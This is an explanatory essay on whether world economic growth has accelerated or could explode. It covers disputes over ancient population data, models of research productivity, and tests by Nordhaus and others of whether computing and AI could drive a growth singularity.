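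*We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane, 2021) examines McEvedy and Jones's book in detail. For Burma, McEvedy and Jones cite a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards, yet they give population figures back to 400 BCE. They assigned the same growth between the years 1 and 1000 to 35% of countries. They also preferred their world total for the year 1 because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they believed population had followed. Using that total to test whether growth was exponential would therefore be circular.

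HYDE puts the uncertainty in its population figures at 95% in 10,000 BCE, 75% in the year 1, 25% in 1700 and 5% in 1900. Estimating output requires further guesses. Maddison assumed that income per person stayed near subsistence until 1500. DeLong measured how income and population growth had moved together since 1820 and projected that relationship backwards. His method gives higher incomes where the estimated population grows faster, so his early output figures are not an independent check on the population figures.

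Roodman defends using such data because ancient China and Rome held censuses, and output roughly followed population until about 1800. These are good reasons to trust the broad rise over 12,000 years, but they help much less in deciding whether growth was faster in the year 1000 than in 1000 BCE.

### Garfinkel's case against the single curve

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel examined the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. He found very little support for it. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book.

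Garfinkel also asked whether the figures would show steady acceleration if they were accurate. He fitted the feedback equation to population data from 10,000 BCE onward, adding one date at a time. B was not clearly above zero until the data reached about 1750, though it was clearly below 1. With data up to 1700, the plausible range for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5.

The dates in the series are unevenly spaced, so growth rates that cover longer periods arguably deserve more weight. Weighting them this way puts B above zero for most of the record, but this result depends mostly on one data point, for 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when people first took up farming. Without that point, B is again indistinguishable from zero until roughly the industrial revolution.

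After that, a positive B is almost unavoidable. Garfinkel gives the example of a population that doesn't grow before 1700 and then grows by 2% a year. Fitting the equation to it produces a B clearly above zero, even though the growth rate changed only once. A high B for the whole record, such as Kremer's, therefore cannot show that growth was already accelerating before the modern era.

The test does not show that early growth was constant either, because its range for B includes zero but also extends nearly to Roodman's 0.55. The figures also rely heavily on McEvedy and Jones, who favoured an exponential curve from the start. Garfinkel concludes that we know little about growth rates before the modern era.

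In the discussion that followed, the AI researcher Paul Christiano showed that the evidence for acceleration depends heavily on the population estimate for the year 1. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the 10,000 years before the year 1 would have multiplied it by 13,000. With about 200 million people alive in the year 1, that implies only about 15,000 in 10,000 BCE, against the usual estimate of 4 million, so growth must have accelerated. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low, and population only doubled between the years 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives 100-fold growth and a starting population of 2 million. That is close enough to 4 million that growth need not have accelerated. Christiano accepted that errors of this size were plausible, and that the case for acceleration between the two revolutions had lost one of its main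 data points.

In newer work, archaeologists use radiocarbon dates to count how many remains a region has from each period. In many regions these counts rise sharply around the time that intensive farming seems to have begun, then level off or fall. This looks more like separate jumps than a smooth curve. However, the counts can also change because people who live differently leave different remains, and Christiano pointed out that a single run of a random, accelerating process can contain similar spurts. Garfinkel himself thought there was about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data don't help in choosing between the two readings.

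### Roodman's reply

One of the two main criticisms in Roodman's comment on the essay was that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when the important question is whether B is above zero, since any positive value means acceleration. Evidence against B = 1 counts against Kremer's version of the theory but not against Roodman's, which has a lower B. Garfinkel agreed and said that the essay had mixed up the two claims in places.

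The other criticism was that nobody had said what would count as a bad fit. If a model is a curve plus an error term, and the errors can be anything, then every curve fits. A proper test has to state how the errors should behave, for example that they should be independent of one another. An S-shaped curve that levels off in 1950 would then fail, because actual population would lie above it in every later decade. Roodman counted Hanson's work among the studies that lacked such a test.

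Garfinkel accepted this too. He proposed that if the single curve were right and the data accurate, an estimate of B for 5000 BCE to 1700 should not fall significantly below 0.5. By that standard, his own result is borderline, because its range ends at about 0.5.

Roodman also objected that Hanson's model gives no reason for the jumps. Taken literally, it implies that the industrial economy already existed two million years ago but was too small to notice. Hanson suggests that a faster kind of growth may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, or that a larger economy may have more chances to discover one. His equations include neither idea.

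Even so, Roodman found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes. The nineteenth-century surge was unlikely under his own model. He thought the episodes might all be in the past.

Economists have since run more explicit tests on a shorter record. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) rises by a roughly constant amount each year, so its percentage growth slowly falls. He estimates that the yearly amount itself increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, again found that constant amounts fit the data better than constant percentages. These results support a few separate breaks, but two of them fall within the last two centuries, where Hanson sees one long transition.

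### A single change of regime

Garfinkel leans towards a third reading, in which the industrial revolution removed some barrier to growth and need not be followed by another jump. He argues that most prominent economic historians see it as a break of this kind. Before it, growth came largely from new crops, newly cleared land and wider markets, and nearly all energy came from plants that people ate, burned or fed to animals. Coal and scientific research changed where both growth and energy came from.

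Comparisons between countries also count against population as the main cause. China had about 30 times as many people as Britain and comparable technology, yet Britain produced a very large share of the key inventions. South Korea has at times grown about ten times as fast as North Korea, a gap that has a great deal to do with institutions and nothing to do with population. If bad institutions can hold back one country for decades, similar barriers could have held back every country before 1700.

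Christiano was not persuaded. If many conditions affect growth, he argued, a jump is hard to explain unless they all changed at once for some reason, since changes at scattered times would produce a fairly smooth curve. He also thought China might well have industrialised within a few centuries of Britain, a short delay in a 12,000-year record. In the same discussion, the economic historian Anton Howes observed that every technology gives a limited boost that eventually runs out, so growth looks exponential when the boosts come close together and stagnant when they are far apart. The effect on total output also depends on the size of the industry. A great advance in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have changed total output because most of the economy was farming.

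### What each reading implies for this century

| Reading | Growth this century | Fit with recent decades |
|---|---|---|
| One accelerating curve | Rises steadily as output grows | Poor, since growth is well below the curve |
| Separate phases | Constant until an unpredictable jump | Good for a simple version, poor for Hanson's preferred one |
| A one-off revolution | No reason to expect another acceleration | Good |

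A series of separate phases could lead to a singularity, just as a single curve could. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson estimates that the next phase would last only a year or so before something else changed. Roodman pointed out that if each phase leads to a faster one, the sequence itself accelerates without limit. Suppose the next phase doubles output every two weeks and lasts for nine doublings, or 18 weeks. If every later phase also has nine doublings, each 150 times as fast as in the previous phase, then all the later phases together take less than a day.

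Philippon suggests treating breaks in productivity as random events with a probability of about 0.5% to 1% a year. That would give a 39% to 63% chance of at least one in the next hundred years, though a break like the one around 1930 would be far smaller than the jumps Hanson describes. The Roots of Progress calls a fixed probability unsatisfying because growth has accelerated over the long run. Garfinkel thinks that anyone convinced of the separate phases should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%, but he gives no date.

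Errors in the early population figures are far too small to explain away the faster growth since 1800, and the well-measured data since 1950 are evidence against a single accelerating curve. Whether growth accelerated between the beginning of farming and about 1500 remains unknown. Reanalysing the same few guesses will not settle this, though better archaeological evidence might.

We cannot tell from recent figures whether growth is in a long phase or has permanently changed regime, since both are consistent with steady growth for now. Output has doubled nearly four times since 1950, while Hanson's earlier phases each lasted about eight or nine doublings. World output would not give much warning of a jump either. In Hanson's example of a phase that first becomes noticeable in 2041, the growth rate rises by 6% that year, which would turn 3% growth into about 3.2%. By 2047 in that example,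 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

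## Why did growth stop accelerating in the twentieth century?

Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for the past 150 years. Americans adopted electricity, the internal combustion engine, tractors and computers during that time, but none of them made growth accelerate, as *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) notes. World output kept accelerating for longer, partly because poorer countries were catching up. Its growth reached 4.9% a year in the 1960s and has been lower in every decade since.

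The usual explanation is that people stopped having more children when output rose, which broke a feedback loop that had probably driven growth for thousands of years. But falling birth rates cannot be the whole explanation, because world population kept growing throughout the twentieth century and the number of researchers grew much faster. Each researcher must also have contributed less to growth.

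### More output, more people, more ideas

In the feedback loop in Kremer's model, higher output feeds more people, who have more ideas, which raise output again. This loop can make growth accelerate because ideas are so easy to copy. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, illustrates this with computers and software. A million workers need a million computers to have one each, but somebody has to write a spreadsheet program only once for all of them to use it.

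Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calls an input "accumulable" if more output leads to more of it. Before about 1880, labour, capital and technology were all accumulable. During the demographic transition that followed, birth rates fell as incomes rose, so extra output made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous. Davidson argues that capital and technology alone did not provide enough feedback to keep growth accelerating.

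The timing of falling birth rates fits the end of the acceleration reasonably well. Birth rates in richer countries began to fall around 1880, and economic growth there levelled off soon afterwards. World population growth peaked in 1968, close to when growth in world output peaked. These two coincidences are only modest evidence, though, and catch-up growth after the Second World War also helps explain why output grew so fast in the 1960s.

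In the popular version of this argument, falling birth rates ended the acceleration towards a singularity in about 1960. Machines partly substituted for people, since one tractor can do the work of many farmhands. But these machines couldn't do research, so building more of them raised output without increasing the number of inventors.

The growth rate did stop rising, but how sudden the break looks depends on the chart. It looks most dramatic on charts that plot doubling times against the number of years before 2020 using a logarithmic scale, which stretches out the last few decades. If the years are counted back from 2100 instead, a straight line passes much closer to the recent points.

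A more serious problem for the argument is that world population rose from 3.0 billion in 1960 to 7.6 billion in 2019. If Kremer's model still held, technology should have been improving two and a half times as fast in 2019 as in 1960, whether the extra people were born because output had risen or for some other reason.

### How research turns into growth

Economists fill the gap with an idea production function, an equation for how fast people improve technology. A simple version is

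growth rate of A = cR / A^β

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent β (beta, not the feedback exponent B) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as technology advances. Kremer's model is the case in which β is zero and the whole population counts as researchers.

The effect of beta is easiest to see when the number of researchers is fixed. If beta is 0, they improve technology by the same percentage every year, so growth is exponential. If beta is 1, they add the same amount every year, which is the additive pattern that Philippon found in productivity data. If beta is above 1, the amount they add each year shrinks.

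Now suppose that beta is 3 and technology improves by 1.5% a year. Each 1% improvement makes a researcher's contribution to growth about 3% smaller, so after a year it is 4.5% smaller. To keep growth at 1.5%, research effort has to rise by 4.5% a year, doubling every 16 years. In general, for steady growth,

growth rate of technology = growth rate of research effort / β

In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, Fernald and Jones (2014) apply this to American data. Research effort grew by 4.2% a year and technology by 1.61%, which implies a beta of about 2.6.

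The equation can explain why growth held steady while the number of researchers soared. It also suggests that steady growth is fragile, because research effort can grow faster than the population only until everyone who could be a researcher is one.

Other theories produce steady growth without a growing population, but Davidson found that nearly all of them do so only if some number in the model has one exact value. A slight change sends growth towards infinity or zero. In one exception, by the economist Pietro Peretto, more research would normally accelerate growth, but new firms keep appearing and spread the research more thinly. The model implies that the number of firms grows faster than population, and that banning new firms would send output to infinity, neither of which is very plausible. Davidson gives about a 75% probability to theories in which growth depends on an expanding research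 effort.

Jones acknowledges that these theories make a similar assumption, that population grows at a constant percentage rate. He defends it by pointing out that living things reproduce in proportion to their numbers. That is a good reason to expect exponential population growth when birth rates are constant, but birth rates have been falling.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The main evidence for a positive beta comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which defines research productivity as the percentage growth per unit of research effort. If beta were zero, research productivity would stay constant.

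For the American economy as a whole, they used growth in total factor productivity as the output of research. To measure the input, they divided spending on research and development, software, books, music and films by the average earnings of men with a college degree. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, and it roughly allows for differences in talent, because less able researchers tend to earn less.

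Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early twenty-first century, while productivity growth fell by a little less than half. Research productivity, meaning growth per unit of research effort, therefore fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. If it had stayed constant, the rise in research effort would have made growth explosive.

Total figures could mislead if the number of products was also growing. If researchers and products both doubled, the number of researchers per product would stay the same. Bloom and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for individual technologies and companies. The ranges in the table come from two versions of each crop calculation.

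| Area | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | −4.4% to −7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | −3.4% to +1.3% | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| Sales of listed US companies | Three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

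In the version that Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) published in the *American Economic Review*, the estimate for the whole economy is about 3.1. Research productivity fell in nearly every case they examined, but one of the cotton calculations shows a rise, and some kinds of cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s before the trend reversed.

Computer chips are the best-known case. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or grew by roughly 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, using patents to estimate how much of each company's research concerned semiconductors. By 2014, keeping up that rate took 18 times as much research as in 1971. Different ways of counting gave increases from 8-fold to 26-fold. Counting Intel alone gives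 347-fold, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects Intel's own growth.

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, yet chips have a much lower beta because the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold over the period. An 18-fold rise in difficulty is small next to that increase. Total factor productivity grew far more slowly, so its beta is much higher even though research productivity fell at a similar yearly rate.

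Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, asks why constant percentage growth should be the standard for judging whether ideas are "harder" to find. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that a question about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve might have been a more accurate title. A 1% improvement is worth far more to today's economy than it was in the 1930s, so their results don't show that modern researchers achieve less of value. But percentage growth is the right standard here because doubling times depend on it.

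The estimates for the whole economy are also rough because official figures miss a lot of research. Jones says they usually omit the work of starting a company, and that most of the research they record is in manufacturing, which employs less than a tenth of American workers. If the figures missed more research in the 1930s than they do now, research effort has risen less than 23-fold. Companies may also spend more than they used to on research that only defends their market position, which would lower research productivity even if useful ideas were no harder to find. However, even halving the measured growth in research effort would leave a beta of about 1.4, so a beta of zero looks very unlikely.

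### Falling birth rates or harder research?

If research was getting harder so quickly, perhaps that ended the acceleration, and the demographic transition just happened to come at the same time. Davidson considers this possible but thinks the demographic transition mattered more. A simple calculation shows why.

Suppose people still turned all their extra output into extra children, and land contributed a tenth of production. Each 1% increase in population would then lower output per person by about 0.1%, because people would have less land each. If total factor productivity rose by 1%, population could grow by about 10% before crowding cancelled the gain. The number of researchers would also grow by 10%, while a beta of 3 would make each of them only 3% less productive, so growth would accelerate.

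If land contributes a third of production, a 1% rise in productivity supports only about 3% more people. The extra researchers then just make up for the extra difficulty, and growth stays constant. Modern economies depend much less on land than farming societies did, so the first case is closer to twentieth-century conditions. Davidson reached a similar conclusion using several growth models. With the old link between output and population, growth would have kept accelerating despite the diminishing returns that Bloom and colleagues measured. Without that link, it would have stopped accelerating even if diminishing returns had been much milder.

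Both changes therefore seem necessary to explain the record. The demographic transition stopped the growth rate of research effort from rising. Research effort still grew exponentially, but this didn't accelerate the economy because research was getting harder. How much each change contributed is less certain, because nobody has measured beta for the centuries before 1900.

### Where the steady 2% came from

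If this theory is right, all long-run growth in output per person comes from population growth. But Jones finds that population growth accounts for only about 0.3 of the 2 percentage points of yearly growth in American output per person since the 1950s.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| A larger share of people doing research | 0.7 | The share cannot rise for ever |
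| More education | 0.5 | Time spent in school is already levelling off |
| Better use of workers and capital | 0.3 | Eventually no waste is left to remove |
| Population growth, which adds researchers | 0.3 | It lasts only while population grows |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 | The share cannot exceed 100% |

Average schooling rose from about 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century. American investment in research, software and similar products rose from around 1% of GDP in the 1930s to more than 6%. Employers also became less likely to shut out talented people. White men's share of American doctors, lawyers and managers fell from 94% in 1960 to 60% by 2010.

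Jones describes the calculation as "back-of-the-envelope", and the 0.3 points for better use of workers and capital is a particularly rough guess. The split between population growth and the rising share of researchers also assumes that 1% more researchers eventually raises output per person by a third of 1%. With the labour force growing by 1% a year, output per person would grow by about 0.3% a year in the long run. At that rate it would take about 230 years to double, compared with 35 years at 2%.

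The 2% trend is long and steady, but the table weakens the case for extending it, because most of the growth since the 1950s came from changes that cannot continue indefinitely.

### If research effort stops growing

Growth would fall to its long-run rate gradually. The next table uses the idea production function with a beta of 3 and assumes that technology is now improving by 1.5% a year. It leaves out education and the other sources of growth.

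| Research effort from now on | Growth after 25 years | Growth after 50 years | Growth after 100 years | Technology after 100 years (now = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 4.5% a year | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 4.5 |
| Rises 1% a year | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 2.1 |
| Stays constant | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 1.8 |
| Falls 1% a year | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.6 |

With a constant number of researchers, technology keeps improving without limit, but ever more slowly. If the number falls by 1% a year, technology never reaches 1.8 times its present level. Such a decline is plausible, because women in high-income countries now have 1.7 children on average, and a stable population needs slightly more than two.

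How quickly growth slows depends heavily on beta. Jones considers an economy that is temporarily growing at 2%, above its long-run rate of 1%. With a beta of 3, it loses half of the extra growth in 14 years. With a beta of 0.2, the value for computer chips, losing half would take 203 years.

A slowdown appears to have begun. Research employment in the United States grew by 3.2% a year from 1981 to 2002 and by 2.1% from 2002 to 2014. In Japan its growth fell from 3.3% to 0.5%. Growth in American total factor productivity also fell, from 1.1% a year between 1990 and 2003 to 0.6% between 2003 and 2022. The theory predicts that slower growth in research will lower productivity growth, though other things could also have caused the fall.

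Liu and McKibbin (2025) surveyed long-term projections of world output per person and found general agreement that its growth will continue to slow because of ageing populations, slower technological progress, weaker investment and stagnating education. The projections are similar for rich countries but differ widely for developing ones.

If the population stopped growing, growth in total world output would fall below 2.5% a year even without a slowdown in technology. It would be about 1.9% if output per person kept growing at its recent pace. Slower technological progress would lower it further.

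The world still has many potential researchers. China and India each have about as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined, and until recently few of them could work at the frontier of research. Women made up only 12% of American inventors in 2020, up from 4% in 1976. Bringing more of these people into research could sustain growth for decades, but it would not restore the old feedback loop, because higher output would still not increase their number.

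### Could growth accelerate again?

The theory that predicts a slowdown also implies that growth could accelerate again if people found a new way to turn output into researchers, such as building machines that can do research. Davidson argues that 120 years of steady growth is not enough to rule this out. World growth was higher than ever before in 1400, at 0.3% a year, and again in 1900, at 3%, so anyone who ruled out faster growth because it had never happened would have been wrong both times.

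A related argument relies on measuring history in doublings of output instead of years. By that measure, a large part of economic history took place during the rapid acceleration around the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Extending the last few decades into the future is still an extrapolation, even if it may feel like common sense, and it uses a much shorter record.

But counting in doublings also makes the recent pause look longer, because world output has doubled about three times since 1960 without any lasting rise in the growth rate. The recent figures are more accurate than the ancient ones, and they come from a world in which richer families have fewer children. Davidson gives the recent figures more weight when forecasting the near future and the long record more weight for distant dates. Adjusting a model like Roodman's to start from actual recent growth delays its prediction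 of explosive growth by about 40 years.

Even the adjusted date assumes that the feedback loop is operating now. If the demographic explanation is right, the long record shows what can happen when output produces more researchers, but we cannot use it to predict when, or whether, output will do so again. Steady growth in the twentieth century is good evidence that growth will not accelerate while the loop is not operating, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if something restored it.

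## Computing power doubles every few years, so why does the economy not?

A quantity that doubles every two years doubles 20 times in 40 years and ends up about a million times as large. The number of transistors on a computer chip has grown at roughly this pace since the early 1970s, while American output per person doubles about once in 40 years. As Jones points out, we each have 100 million times as many transistors on our desks as people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive.

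American incomes have kept growing at about their old rate since 1970, although Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that anyone who knew then how cheap computing would become might have expected most workers to be obsolete by now. Growth did not speed up mainly because an industry raises total growth only in proportion to its share of the economy. Computing's share has stayed small because its prices fall about as fast as its output grows.

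### What Moore's law measures

Moore's law describes growth in the number of transistors on a chip, not in speed, price or usefulness. Speed and price have improved at least as quickly. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2012, so it roughly halved every year.

Usefulness grows much more slowly than computing power, even in AI research. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found that computing resources doubled about every two years, while the numbers of AI papers and patents doubled every ten. They explain the difference by how research organisations divide their income. About 80% goes to staff and 20% to capital, which Douglas and Verstyuk treat as computing. In standard theory, a 20% share means that 1% more computing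 raises research output by 0.2%. With the same staff, doubling computing therefore multiplies output by 2^0.2, or 1.15, so output takes five doublings of computing, or ten years, to double.

Douglas and Verstyuk took the 20% from payroll data instead of choosing it to fit the trend, which makes the match more convincing. But the match doesn't hold for every measure. Scores on AI benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, and so did patents after 2012.

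### Kurzweil's growth forecasts

The inventor Ray Kurzweil was an early and influential advocate of the view that progress in computing would speed up the whole economy. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technology improves exponentially because people use each generation of tools to build the next. He also argued that the rate of improvement rises, because a technology attracts more investment as it becomes more cost-effective.

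Kurzweil's main evidence was the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Transistor chips were the fifth technology in this sequence. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and another technology to take over.

Kurzweil thought that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling every decade, and that the economy's underlying growth rate would do the same. He objected to official projections that assumed 3.5% growth for the next fifty years. He expected recessions to be shallow and short, and calculated that share prices would triple if investors accepted his argument. Figures at the time seemed to support him. Growth in American labour productivity had risen from 1.6% a year before 1994 to 2.4%, and reached 5.3% in one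 quarter of 2000.

If America's annual growth rate had started at 3.5% in 2001 and doubled every decade, it would have reached 7% in 2011, 14% in 2021 and about 20% in 2026. The economy would now be roughly ten times its 2001 size. But growth exceeded 3.5% in only two years between 2002 and 2024, according to *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Those years were 2004, during the housing boom, and 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. The period also included the deepest recession since the 1930s. The Dow Jones share index did triple, but that took about twenty years.

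In a 2024 book, Kurzweil argued that official figures miss much of the growth. When the Massachusetts Institute of Technology bought a computer for $3.1 million in 1963, the purchase added that amount to economic activity. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times as powerful but adds only a few hundred dollars. Many online services are free, so GDP leaves out most of their value to users. He values the time Americans spend on social media at more than $1 trillion a year.

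That is a large sum, but it is only about 5% of American GDP. If this value built up from nothing over 15 years, official figures understated growth by about a third of a percentage point a year. Nordhaus's own estimates of the missing growth are smaller, though two of them contain slips in arithmetic:

- Nordhaus puts the uncounted value of personal internet use at $135 billion in 2015, which would add 0.04 points a year to growth. His assumptions are 245 million adults, half an hour a day each and a net value of $9 an hour. These multiply out to about $400 billion, or 0.11 points a year.
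- Consumers' purchases of information technology make up about 2.5% of GDP. If official figures understated productivity growth in these products by 10% a year, Nordhaus says, they would understate total growth by 0.025 points. The correct product is 0.25 points.

Even with the corrections, growth would not rise from 2% to 14%. Earlier inventions such as antibiotics and indoor plumbing also brought benefits that GDP missed, so correcting the whole historical record might not reveal any acceleration. Businesses bought 77% of information technology in 2002, and if an airline, for example, uses free software to fill its planes more efficiently, the gain appears in its measured output.

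### How an industry's share limits its contribution

An industry's contribution to growth is roughly its share of the economy multiplied by its own growth rate. Suppose information technology makes up 4% of the economy and its output doubles every two years, which is growth of 41% a year. It contributes

0.04 × 41% = 1.6 percentage points.

If the other 96% of the economy grows by 1% a year, it contributes about 1 point, and total growth is 2.6%. The real industry grows by less than 41% a year. At that rate it would contribute 1.6 points, which in an economy growing by 2% a year would leave only 0.4 points for everything else. Much of what the industry sells, such as installation and technical support, doesn't improve as fast as chips do.

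The same method works for productivity, with different weights. Syverson (2026) multiplies each sector's productivity growth by its share of all hours worked, so a sector that employs few people contributes little even if it sells a lot.

An industry with a constant share of the economy and a constant growth rate adds the same number of percentage points to total growth every year. It can keep total growth higher, but it can't make growth accelerate unless its share rises. The table continues the example with two cases. In the first, the price of information technology stays the same relative to other prices, so its share rises with its output. In the second, its relative price halves every two years, so spending on it stays constant while the rest of the economy expands.

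| Years from the start | Share, steady price | Total growth, steady price | Share, halving price | Total growth, halving price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 18% | 8.4% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 55% | 23% | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| 15 | 87% | 36% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 97% | 40% | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Computing progresses equally fast in both cases. If the price holds steady, total growth passes 30% after about 12 years, but if the price keeps halving, total growth slowly falls.

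### Why computing's share has not risen

The real economy has been much closer to the second case. Jones measures the share of American value added that is earned by computers, much as wages are earned by workers. This share rose during the 1990s to a peak of just under 4.5% in 2000. It has since fallen by about a third, to around 3%, although computers are now everywhere. An earlier chart from Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, used a different measure and put the share between about 2% and 3.2%, so the exact level is uncertain.

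American productivity also grew faster from the mid-1990s until the mid-2000s, when computing was an unusually large share of the economy and was improving quickly. This fits the share arithmetic, though one episode isn't enough to prove the connection.

Whether falling prices raise or lower an industry's share depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how readily buyers switch towards something that becomes cheaper. If σ is above 1, a 1% fall in its relative price raises the relative quantity people buy by more than 1%, so its share of spending rises. If σ is below 1, they buy only a little more and its share falls. For two kinds of goods, the ratio of spending on the cheaper one to spending on the other grows by approximately

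(σ − 1) × the yearly fall in its relative price.

Nordhaus gives an example in which σ is 1.25 and computer prices fall by 10% a year. The ratio then rises by 2.5% a year, which takes the share of computers from 2.0% to 2.6% over a decade. Total growth rises only from 1.20% to 1.26%. Even when buyers respond strongly to lower prices, a small industry takes a long time to have much effect on total growth.

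Applying the same formula to Jones's data gives a rough estimate of σ for computers as an input to production. Computing's share fell by one third over 25 years, or about 1.6% a year. If the relative price of computing fell by 10% a year, σ would be about 0.84, and if it fell by 20%, about 0.92. Both are only a little below 1, so a moderate change in how widely people can use computing could make its share start rising.

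Computing may still have been important to growth. Jones suggests that computers, like earlier inventions, may have kept growth from falling below 2%. This would fit the evidence that new ideas have been getting harder to find.

### Nordhaus's seven tests

Nordhaus used this reasoning to test whether the American economy was approaching a singularity, which he defined as growth of more than 20% a year. He thought it could happen if consumers spent a growing share of their money on goods that improve quickly, or if businesses replaced other inputs with computers and software.

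The second route is more powerful because computers and software are themselves products. Cheaper computing raises output, and people can invest part of the extra output in more computing. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, a σ of 1.25 between labour and information capital, and capital that becomes 10% more productive every year. Growth rises past the top of his chart after about 70 years. In *Failed Singularity Model*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson stresses that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes.

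Nordhaus derived seven predictions and compared them with official American data.

| Prediction | What the data show | Supports a singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers shift their spending towards goods that become cheaper | From 1929 to 2012, they shifted slightly towards goods that became dearer | No |
| Productivity growth rises | Total factor productivity grew by 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight downward trend | No |
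| Capital receives a rising share of income | The share has risen by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Yes |
| Capital goods get cheaper at an increasing rate, relative to wages | Prices fell by 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, 1.5% in 1990–2000 and 0.5% in 2000–2012 | No |
| Capital grows much faster than output | The ratio of capital to output fell by 0.5%, 1.2% and 0.2% a year in the same periods | No |
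| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Its share rose from 4.6% in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012 | Yes |
| Wages grow faster | Real pay grew by 1.8% a year in 1960–1990, 2.0% in 1990–2000 and 1.1% in 2000–2013 | No |

In the consumer test, Nordhaus measured how spending in up to 89 categories changed when their relative prices changed. The estimate of σ was about 0.8 with the periods pooled and about 1.2 from 1990 onwards, but the later estimate could easily be due to chance. Results also varied among information products. Prices of information equipment fell by 21% a year and its share of spending rose by 4.7% a year, whereas photographic equipment became cheaper and lost share. In a group of well-measured industries, the shift in spending reduced consumption growth by only about 0.1 points a year, mostly because of petrol.

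Nordhaus turned the two positive results into dates by extending the trends in a straight line or at a constant percentage rate. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of income. Capital's share starts at around 40% and rises by 0.47 percentage points a year, so it would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years. His summary table instead gives 100 years, plus or minus 20, which would be about 2115.

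Information capital is even further from dominating. Nordhaus says only that it would take more than a century to reach 80%. If the figures in the table keep growing as they have, it would get there around 2150. Software and research account for most of the rise since 1990, while the share of computers and other information equipment fell.

Tests based on shares of income or of the capital stock are the most useful, because they depend much less on how well statisticians measure quality improvements. But Nordhaus had no good explanation for the rise in capital's share. Other economists attributed much of it to housing or measurement errors, so it may have little to do with computers. Extending a trend in this way is also a crude way to forecast a process that is supposed to accelerate. If a singularity were approaching, it could arrive earlier than these dates.

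The five negative results partly overlap. Wages usually follow productivity, for example, so slow growth in both is largely one piece of evidence. One commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* reduced the tests to two facts: productivity growth has not sped up, and the shares of capital and information technology are rising too slowly to matter for about a century. The commenter still put the probability of a singularity by 2100 somewhat below 50%, partly because the tests cover a short period. Nordhaus called his conclusion tentative and suggested repeating the tests as new data arrive.

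### What has changed since

The journal version of Nordhaus's study appeared in 2021, and more recent figures have mostly weakened the case for a singularity on his measures. Productivity growth has stayed slow, and computers' share of income has fallen. If capital's share of income had kept rising at 0.47 points a year, it would now be about 46%. Jones starts his simulations of future growth from 38.2%, which suggests the rise has stopped, though the two economists may define capital's share differently.

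The theory has changed more. Nordhaus's production-side route to a singularity requires information capital to be a good substitute for labour across the economy. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) show in *Data-Driven Automation* that growth can explode without this condition. In their model, work generates data, which firms use to train AI. This makes machines better at the tasks they already do and lets them take over new ones. If people also keep investing in machines, output in the model becomes infinite at a finite date, even when tasks are poor substitutes for each other.

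A low σ in past data therefore doesn't rule out a later acceleration, because it describes how the economy used computers for the tasks they could do at the time, and they can become able to do more. The model also gives a reason to expect slow progress, because without new investment the share of tasks that people do shrinks by a smaller percentage each year.

### How fast AI is improving

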